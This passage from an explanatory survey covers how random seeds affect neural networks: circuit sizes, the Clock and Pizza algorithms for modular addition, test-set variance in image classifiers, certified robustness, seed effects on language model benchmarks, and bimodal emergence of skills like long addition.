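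For seed 21, He and colleagues also tested models saved during training. Between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The success rate of the best pair of heads was 95.8%, then 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and finally 96.3%. At the 95% threshold, the circuit size therefore went from two heads to three and back to two. At the 90% threshold, it never rose above two. The model's internal workings shifted a little while its accuracy held steady, but the change in circuit size greatly exaggerates this shift, because the pair's success rate moved by only two or three percentage points.

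Newer models vary too. Three models in the Qwen2.5 family name the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the model with 1.5 billion weights needs two heads, while the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each need three. These models differ in size as well as seed, and a larger model does not always have a larger circuit.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Counting components shows that networks differ without explaining what they do differently. For modular addition, researchers have worked out the actual calculations.

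Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again at zero when it reaches a fixed number p, called the modulus. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 plus 6 gives 2, because 14 is 2 more than 12.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that had learned this task, as part of their work on grokking (covered in a later section). In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called that network's method the Clock and found another, which they called the Pizza. Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle, with each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. With p = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30° further round than the last, as on a clock.

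The Clock adds the two angles. The network does this by multiplying coordinates:

x = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

y = cos(wa)·sin(wb) + sin(wa)·cos(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is the correct sum:

score(c) = x·cos(wc) + y·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

For 8 + 6, the angles are 240° and 180°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

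The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the midpoint is on the opposite side, at 30°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each line has its own pair of opposite slices, hence the name. To get the answer, the network has to double the angle, because 30° doubles to 60° and 210° doubles to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.

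Doubling an angle requires no multiplication of the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A network can compute absolute values with two ReLUs, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). In the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues give, the network computes

x = |cos wa + cos wb|/2 − |sin wa + sin wb|/2

and gets y from the same formula after turning both points back by 45°. For 8 + 6, x is 0.32 and y is 0.61. Scoring the answers as the Clock does gives 0.69 for the answer 2, 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1, so 2 wins. Trained networks use a more complicated sum of absolute values, but the scores follow the same approximate formula:

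score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor at the front is a weakness of the Pizza. It shrinks to zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other, as 2 and 8 do on a clock, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have this midpoint but different sums.

Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite, but a single circle still handles nearly opposite pairs poorly. Networks therefore use several circles with different values of k. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs, while all six circles together gave 100%. Pairs that were nearly opposite on three of the circles were close together on the other three, which could compensate for the weakness. The finished network hardly used these other three. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these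 circles helped early in training and that weight decay later weakened them.

The formulas also fit real networks closely enough to tell the two methods apart. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Another test compares the gradients for the two inputs. The Pizza starts by adding the two points, so a small change to either one has the same effect, and the gradients should point the same way. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they do, was 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in a Clock network.

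### What moves a network from one method to the other

The Clock has to multiply its inputs, and attention makes this easy. An attention head multiplies the information from each position by a weight that depends on the input, so the result contains products of input values. Zhong and colleagues varied this ability with a setting they call the attention rate. At 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at 0 the weights are constant, so attention can only add.

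Networks with low attention rates mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, while those with high rates mostly learned the Clock. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they mostly learned the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width strengthens a network's ordinary layers more than its attention. All the networks they compared had perfect accuracy on held-out examples, so the two algorithms could not be told apart by test accuracy. But each training run had its own randomly chosen attention rate, so these results are better evidence about the effect of settings than about the effect of seeds.

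A single network can hold several Pizzas at once, one for each circle. It is less clear whether it can also combine a Clock with a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues call such hybrids possible, because the change from one method to the other is gradual and a network could use some circles for a Clock and others for a Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, later wrote that Zhong and colleagues had shown this coexistence, which is a stronger claim than the original.

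Some networks use neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Among transformers with perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer passed a strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks for future work.

### The dispute over permutations

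Chris Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that different networks form similar features and circuits, an idea known as the universality hypothesis. If it is true, what researchers learn from one network will often apply to others. The Pizza algorithm and a disagreement about how networks trained on permutations work both seemed to be evidence against the hypothesis.

A permutation is a reordering of a list. The network receives two permutations and must output the result of applying one after the other. This task and modular addition are both forms of group multiplication, so one method might work for both.

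Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The Clock is a special case, because its rotations around a circle can be written as matrices of this kind.

In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized classes of permutations. One such grouping sorts permutations by where they send the first item. If some neurons detect where the first item ends up and others detect where the second and third end up, together they leave only one possible answer.

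McCracken and colleagues, who give this account of the dispute, treat the coset result as a refutation of the earlier one, but they are not neutral because their own theory builds on cosets. The two descriptions overlap mathematically. Any pattern of responses that depends only on the coset is a weighted sum of entries from representation matrices, so finding such entries in a network's weights does not rule out a coset circuit. Researchers have to test which operations the network performs to decide between the two descriptions.

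### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks, Pizzas and coset circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

McCracken and colleagues found that in all their networks, the response of each first-layer neuron rises and falls in a wave as each input increases. If a neuron's wave has 11 peaks over the numbers 0 to 65, it repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 1, 7 and 13. Numbers like these, which have the same remainder when divided by 6, form a coset. With 67 numbers, which is prime, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron responds most strongly to one number and slightly less to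 those six places away. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers it responds to an approximate coset. Each neuron narrows down the possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies together single out one.

To test this description, they replaced the neurons' actual inputs with fitted waves, and many of the networks kept 100% accuracy. Simple waves in a and in b were enough for ordinary multilayer networks at every depth, but deeper transformers also needed waves in a + b after the first layer.

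This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but the Clock and the Pizza still differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Clocks and Pizzas match at that level of description, but the Clock multiplies where the Pizza takes absolute values. One measurable effect is that only the Pizza's scores drop for nearly opposite numbers. Predicting which inputs a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description.

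The abstract description is also so broad that almost any neuron with a wave-shaped response fits the definition of an approximate coset. Evidence against the theory would therefore mainly have to come from networks that do not use waves. The theory's extension to permutations relies on Stander and colleagues' result, and McCracken and colleagues say they have not tested the many groups that lie between modular addition and permutations.

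### Where efficiency was measured

Two different circuits can be equally efficient. Zhong and colleagues did not measure whether a Clock or a Pizza needs fewer weights or neurons, so their results do not show which is the better solution. The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, so it might need more circles, but they did not test this.

McCracken and colleagues measured one kind of efficiency, the number of different wave frequencies a network uses. There are 29 possible frequencies when the modulus is 59. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learn all the available frequencies. A network uses only a handful if it has a second hidden layer or learns its own representation of each number, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. Earlier studies of such networks found between three and seven.

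A handful is enough because wrong answers rarely score well on several frequencies at once. With m frequencies, an answer's score is the sum of m waves, and all of them peak at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are random, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

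where n is the modulus. For n = 59, five frequencies give a 90% chance that the correct answer leads by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For n = 5,900, nine are enough, although 2,950 are available.

The networks that use every frequency are therefore far from the most efficient in this sense, but using all the frequencies gives the correct answer the largest possible lead over wrong ones. A network with fewer frequencies doesn't necessarily have fewer weights, since it can devote many neurons to each frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why extra layers or learned representations make networks switch to so few.

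### Attention heads across seeds

Modular addition is a small artificial task, but the Pythia suite allows a similar comparison for language models because its developers trained several models from different seeds on the same text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. He looked for heads that attend to the previous token (a word or part of a word) by measuring the average share of each head's attention that went to that token.

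These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every seed, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens in the training data. Trott tracked the strongest such head in each model over training. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. High correlations are not surprising, since all the curves rise, but the shared timing is still striking. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier and focused more strongly on the previous token.

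In the smallest model, these heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Trott concludes that they appear at consistent times but in less consistent locations.

Trott measured only where each head directs its attention. Two heads that both attend to the previous token may pass on different information, and he did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. His results suggest that models trained from different seeds develop similar heads on a similar schedule, but leave open whether the models use those heads in the same way.

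### Different circuits from the same network

Before researchers can conclude that networks trained from two seeds have different circuits, they need to know how much their method's results vary for a single network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this variation can be large.

The experiment used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights and a simple copying task. After seeing A B C D, some other words and then A B C, the model should predict D. The task had five versions, which used rare words, common words, two levels in between and a mixture. A program called ACDC found the circuits by testing the connections between components one at a time and removing those that barely affected the output. Repeating this three times for each model and version produced 75 circuits.

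The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and looked different, but the connections found only for one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Even repeating the analysis with the same group of words produced different circuits, so the differences between circuits don't show that the models handle rare words with a separate mechanism.

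Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If a model has two routes for the same information, ACDC can remove either one and keep the other, and small differences in the test sentences can determine which one stays. They cite work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who listed every possible circuit in very small networks and often found several that reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

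Their tests could have missed a real difference, so they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy an answer from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six of these models, switching off components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the circuit tests detected the difference. For the copying task, however, the tests could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests also did not cover differences inside individual components.

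This objection is strong against studies that run a search program once on each seed and compare the resulting diagrams. It is weaker against He and colleagues' counts, because they tried every set of units in the recurrent networks and every pair of heads in the GPT-2 models, rather than letting a search program choose between equivalent circuits. At the 90% threshold, exactly one pair of heads worked in each of the five seeds.

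## How much test performance varies between seeds

Runs that differ only in their seed rarely finish with exactly the same test accuracy. Some seeds may lead to better networks, which would mean that training often stops short of a result it could have reached from another start. But because a test set is a finite sample, a network can also score higher by happening to get a few more of those particular examples right, in which case it will do no better on new data.

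### Ten thousand seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much test performance varies between seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. He trained a nine-layer network from 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each, and from 500 seeds for a minute each. Training from scratch on ImageNet, a much larger collection, would have exceeded his computing budget, so he took networks that others had already trained, gave each a new final layer and continued training with 50 seeds.

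| Training | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 89.01% | 90.83% |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 90.14% | 91.41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 pretrained with labels | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.25% | 75.69% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 | 74.98% | 75.35% |
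| ImageNet, vision transformer pretrained without labels | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 76.63% | 77.09% |

The standard deviation measures a typical distance from the mean, so the best and worst runs are further apart than it might suggest. On CIFAR-10, the best and worst short runs differ by 1.82 points, or 182 test images. Picard notes that computer vision researchers often treat a gap of that size, or of half a point on ImageNet, as a publishable improvement. A researcher who tries many small variations of a method and reports the best one is also trying many seeds, perhaps without realising it.

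If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 runs will typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean and the worst about as far below it. Here that gives 90.9% and 89.1%, close to what Picard found, so his best seeds are what we would expect from the tail of a narrow distribution. The gap between best and worst grows with the number of seeds, so the standard deviation is a fairer basis for comparing experiments.

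In the long runs, accuracy stopped rising around the 25th pass through the training data, but the spread between seeds did not shrink after that. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. He cautioned that better training might reduce the spread, since his CIFAR-10 networks were only about as accurate as the best of 2016. He also noted that his ImageNet runs all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably made them more alike than runs from scratch would be.

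### Luck with the test images

We would also see a steady spread in test performance if every seed produced an equally good network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that this explains nearly all of the spread for standard image classifiers.

Suppose that, over many runs, a fraction pᵢ of the networks gets test image i wrong. For an easy image pᵢ is close to 0, and for an ambiguous one it may be close to a half. In a single run, an error on image i is then like the toss of a biased coin, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of test images, n. If an error on one image says nothing about errors on the others, the variances add up:

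variance of the error rate = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n²

Only images that some networks get right and others get wrong add to this sum. Suppose every run gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right, and half of the runs get each of the other 1,000 wrong. The average error rate is 5%. The sum is 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, so the variance of the error rate is 250 / 10,000² = 0.0000025 and the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. Some networks will score half a point above others, even though all of them would have the same expected error rate on new images of the same kind.

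To test whether real errors are independent in this way, Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42%. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and he observed 0.149. Errors on pairs of images were also close to independent. In one pair, 36.2% of the networks got the first image right and 60.7% got the second right. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Out of about 50 million pairs, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

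In his other, more direct test, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and checked whether networks that did well on the first half also did well on the second. After 64 passes, they hardly did. The best of the 60,000 seeds on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

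Short training gave a different result. After four passes, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, and the observed spread was far larger than independent errors can produce. The excess over the formula is an estimate of how much the networks really differ. More exactly, Jordan proves that

n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance from the formula)

is on average equal to the variance of the networks' true error rates, meaning their error rates on an unlimited supply of similar images.

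| Passes through the data | Best minus worst of 60,000 runs | Observed standard deviation | Standard deviation if errors are independent | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.6 points | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 1.4 points | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

Perhaps some runs are further along than others after four passes and so do better on all kinds of images. By the end of training, the real differences have almost disappeared. Jordan found much the same when he trained 1,000 networks from scratch on ImageNet. The observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, and the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points.

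### Predicting the spread without repeating the training

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derived the size of the chance spread from the error rate alone. He relied on a property that other researchers had found to hold approximately. For example, among images that 30% of runs label as positive, about 30% are positive.

Take images that a fraction q of runs labels positive. A share q of them is positive, and on those a run errs with probability 1 − q. The remaining share, 1 − q, is negative, and on those a run errs with probability q. The average error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q). The coin-toss variance for each of these images is q(1 − q), which is exactly half as much. If the networks do not really differ, it follows that

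variance of the error rate ≈ average error rate / 2n

Jordan checked this on 511 two-class tasks, which he made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The formula accounted for 99.6% of the differences in spread between the tasks.

With more than two classes, chance produces somewhat less variation than this, so the formula gives a rough upper limit. For Picard's CIFAR-10 networks, which had error rates of 9% to 10%, that limit is about 0.22 points, and he observed variation of 0.20 and 0.23 points. Luck with the test images could therefore account for most of the variation, and his results do not establish that some seeds are intrinsically better.

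The standard deviation given by the formula also depends on the size of the test set. At a 5% error rate, it is 0.16 points with 10,000 test examples and 0.5 points with 1,000, so a one-point gap between two runs means very little on the smaller test set.

Some training set-ups do produce real differences between seeds. When Jordan doubled the learning rate (the step size) from its best value, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated real variance grew fivefold. Some seeds also fail badly when researchers adapt the large version of the language model BERT to a small data set (covered in a later section).

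### What equal average accuracy leaves open

Jordan's result covers only average accuracy on data like the training data. On that measure, it is strong evidence that gradient descent performs consistently, because hundreds of thousands of different random choices led to almost the same accuracy. It does not show that this accuracy is the best available, since every run could fall short by the same amount.

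Summers and Dinneen trained networks with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found that two runs disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images. Averaging the predictions of two networks raised accuracy by about 1.8 points. This shows that a better classifier existed than any single run had found, but the combined classifier uses twice as many weights, so a single network of the original size might not be able to match it.

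Two networks can also have equal accuracy, and even agree on nearly every label, but differ in how confident they are in those labels. In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) point out that accuracy depends only on which side of a decision boundary each example falls. They instead compare the full distribution of a network's outputs before it assigns labels.

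Average accuracy differs between seeds when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks on four other collections of images.

| Test images | Estimated real standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, a shifted collection | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted collection with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
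| ImageNet-Sketch, made up of sketches | 0.257 |

With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, a group of 50 runs will usually contain two networks whose true accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch differs by more than a point. Networks that did well on ImageNet-Sketch tended to do somewhat better on ImageNet-R too, but their accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was almost no help in predicting their accuracy on ObjectNet.

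Jordan does not claim to know why this happens, but he cites a theory by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues that fits his results. When the training data give no information about a feature, the network's response to that feature stays largely as it was at initialisation. In the two-weight model from the first section, for example, one start ended at (1, 1) and another at (1.2, 0.8), and both are perfect on data like the training data. If the second input is zero at test time, the first network outputs x and the second outputs 1.2x, when the right answer is 2x, so the seed affects the test error even though it had no effect on the training loss.

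### Certified robustness

Seeds can also greatly affect a network's certified robustness. An image classifier is robust at an image x if it gives the same label to every image whose pixels all lie within a small limit ε of the pixels of x. Testing many such images can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, so a program called a verifier tries to prove that there are none. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which the verifier finds a proof.

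Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained small four-layer networks either to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST or to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, using ten seeds for each task. They ran a leading verifier on 100 test images per network, with a five-minute limit per proof.

| Task | ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation over 10 seeds (points) | Correlation between two sets of 50 images |
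|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 45.5% |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% |

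The test accuracy of the digit networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. The standard deviation of their certified robustness at ε = 0.007 was 28.9 points, about 500 times larger, and robustness differed by as much as 83 points between networks.

We can use Jordan's formula to check whether luck with the test images might explain this. The variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most a quarter, so if the outcomes for 100 images are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy cannot exceed 5 percentage points. The standard deviation for the digit networks is far above that limit, so the networks must really differ. The last column of the table supports this, since networks that did well on the first 50 digits almost always did well on the next 50.

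The Mars results are less clear. At five of the six values of ε, the standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3 points, so chance could account for much of that variation. Le and Cao take the low correlations to suggest that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on new images. They may be right, but ten seeds are too few to measure a correlation well. A measured correlation of 31% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −40% to 80%.

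The choice of ε exaggerates the differences between the digit networks. Mean certified robustness falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as ε goes from 0.006 to 0.008, so a small difference in how much change a network can tolerate determines whether most of its images pass or fail. The spread of 28.9 points at ε = 0.007 suggests that the networks' tolerances differ by only roughly 0.001, or about a seventh.

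Part of the variation may come from the length of training. Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4% on digits or 84% on frost, so some seeds may have trained longer than others. A proof can also fail because the verifier ran out of time rather than because the network is fragile.

Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers that claim improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without reporting confidence intervals. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing, but the comparison is inexact because they trained their networks only for accuracy. Methods in this field typically train for robustness as well, which may make it vary less between seeds. Their results do show that networks trained only for accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, which the loss did not measure.

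### Language models

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is expensive, so researchers seldom repeat it. The largest public set of repeats comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine new runs to the existing one at each of five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same collection of text, but the seed changed the starting weights and how the text was cut up and ordered.

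Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was mostly consistent across the ten seeds of each model size. On the four benchmarks where every model beat random guessing, van der Wal and colleagues found only two runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both were at the largest size, and they were the only runs in which the loss suddenly spiked during training.

Simple statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, set these two runs apart from the others long before their accuracy fell. Researchers could use these statistics to stop a bad run early, but this would save little training, because predicting the final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

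Models with similar scores still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement with the original run peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had only just begun to do better than chance, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. The low agreement partly reflects how weak these small models are, because a model's choice is close to random when it hasn't learned the answer. Even so, it fits the pattern in image classification, where average scores are stable but individual answers change from seed to seed.

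Larger models do not necessarily have steadier scores. In Allen-Zhu (2025), *Physics of Language Models*, which compares different designs of language model, eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, produced the following swings:

| Benchmark | Swing between seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | up to 4 |
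| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | up to 3 |
| Other benchmarks of the same suite | 1 to 3 |
| FDA (extracting facts from documents) | up to 9 |
| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | up to 8 |
| Other tasks where the model writes its answer | 3 to 5 |

Scores still varied substantially when Allen-Zhu fixed the order of the data and changed only the starting weights. But scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing a plausible ending, were fairly stable, and so was the average quality of the models' text predictions. He concludes that at this scale, a two-point gain from a new design is often noise.

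Chance alone can produce a swing between seeds, even if the models are equally good. With eight seeds, the best and worst scores are typically about 2.8 standard deviations apart. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, independent errors can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points, and so a swing of up to about 4.5 points. On 5,000 questions, the maximum swing expected from chance falls to about 2 points. Jordan's split test could easily separate luck from real differences here, since it only requires comparing the eight models' scores on two halves of each benchmark.

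After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor answers that earn a reward. Repeated runs are likely to matter at least as much there. Summers and Dinneen note that researchers already consider randomness a serious obstacle to reproducing reinforcement learning results in general. Allen-Zhu adds that after this stage, it is hard to tell whether a language model's gain came from its design, its pretraining, the reinforcement learning or chance.

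### Where the variation comes from

A seed usually controls several random choices at once. Summers and Dinneen separated them by varying one at a time and holding the rest fixed. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 100 times for each row of this table:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
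| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random alterations of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level routines on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Varying all four sources together gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points, hardly more than varying any one of them alone. If the sources contributed independently, their variances would add, and the standard deviation would be about 0.47 points. Tiny rounding differences in the processor's routines had as much effect as a new set of starting weights. A small language model showed the same pattern.

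Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability. Training magnifies any small difference between two runs until they differ about as much as two unrelated runs, so a second source of randomness adds little further variation. The same magnification explains why changing one starting weight by the smallest possible amount, as the first section described, produces about as much variation as changing the seed.

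Jordan repeated the experiment with a slightly larger change, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the changed network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, while two networks trained from different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Changing only the first batch of data, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

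Small differences between runs take time to grow during training. In Jordan's short runs, a nudged network disagreed with the original on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, while two networks with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. When he trained for a single pass, varying one source of randomness gave 25% to 40% less variance than varying all of them. After 64 passes, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when everything varied.

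These results may help explain a disagreement in earlier research. Stanislav Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights mattered more than the order of the data, while Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues found the opposite. Jordan points out that Fort's team used a learning rate lower than the best value. If a low learning rate slows the magnification, as short training cuts it off, the starting weights could keep an influence that they lose in longer or faster training. None of these studies tested that directly.

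The first few steps are not especially sensitive either. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let their random choices differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the beginning, and delaying the split further reduced the variation only gradually.

Searching for lucky starting weights therefore makes little sense for fully trained networks of this kind. If some starting weights were much better than others, holding them fixed would have removed some of the variation in accuracy, but it removed almost none. With only 25 weights, the networks for the Game of Life depended much more on their starting weights. Successful starting weights usually still worked after one sign was flipped, whereas newly drawn ones rarely worked.

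## Skills that some seeds learn and others do not

Suppose we train the same network with 100 different random seeds, and 30 runs score 95% on a test while the other 70 score 5%. The average is 32%, which no run scored. Such results are bimodal, meaning they fall into two separate groups. Someone who trained a single run would probably conclude that the network cannot do the task, and an average of three or four runs would not reveal the groups either.

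The 30 successful runs also prove that a network of this size can do the task, so the other 70 failed because training did not find a solution, not because they lacked capacity.

### Addition with longer numbers

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such groups by training small transformers from 200 seeds at each of many sizes. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. To make the addition easier, the networks wrote the answer last digit first, and the input marked each digit's position. An answer counted only if all of it was correct. Every network trained until it had converged on the lengths it practised, so the test measured whether its method also worked for longer numbers.

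The smallest networks all failed. Highly successful runs first appeared at two attention heads per layer in networks with six layers, and at three layers in networks with eight heads per layer. At many sizes from there up, the runs split into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. As the networks grew, more of the runs were in the high-accuracy group.

The most common score jumped abruptly at a certain size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. The exception was the step from two to three layers, where success became possible quite suddenly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. A study with one run per size would usually put the threshold too high, at the size where most runs succeed.

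This bears on a long dispute about "emergent" abilities in language models, which Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022 as absent in smaller models and appearing abruptly in larger ones. Researchers usually plot one run per size, which can easily make a smooth rise in the chance of learning an ability look like a jump. Suppose the chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance that all the runs up to some size fail and all the larger ones succeed. In most other cases, the ability seems to appear at one size and disappear at a larger one.

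Using the same seed at every network size does not help, because the starting weights it gives a small network have no meaningful relation to those it gives a larger one. With the same data and training settings, Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with size for some seeds and jumped for others.

They also trained networks to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds per size. As network width increased, the average accuracy on long sequences first fell and then rose again. Among the runs with more than 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout, and the dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

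### Can the scoring create the groups?

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps are a "mirage" that comes from the way researchers score answers. If a network gets each of 40 digits right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
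| 98% | 45% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

Steady improvement in per-digit accuracy therefore looks like a sudden jump. The same effect could split seeds into two groups, because runs with 90% and 99.9% per-digit accuracy score at opposite ends of the scale.

Zhao and colleagues checked this with a measure that has no right-or-wrong cutoff. For each sum, they computed the network's loss on each token of the correct answer, given the correct tokens before it, and took the largest. They then averaged these largest losses over the test set. The addition runs still formed two groups. In the counting task, the failing group was more spread out, and where only a quarter of the runs failed, it appeared only as a wide bump in the tail of the distribution.

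This answers the objection that a hard cutoff creates the groups, but a continuous measure such as p⁴⁰ can also exaggerate a difference. The better evidence is that the groups appear in accuracy, worst loss and the lowest probability given to any correct token, since these measures stretch the scale in different ways.

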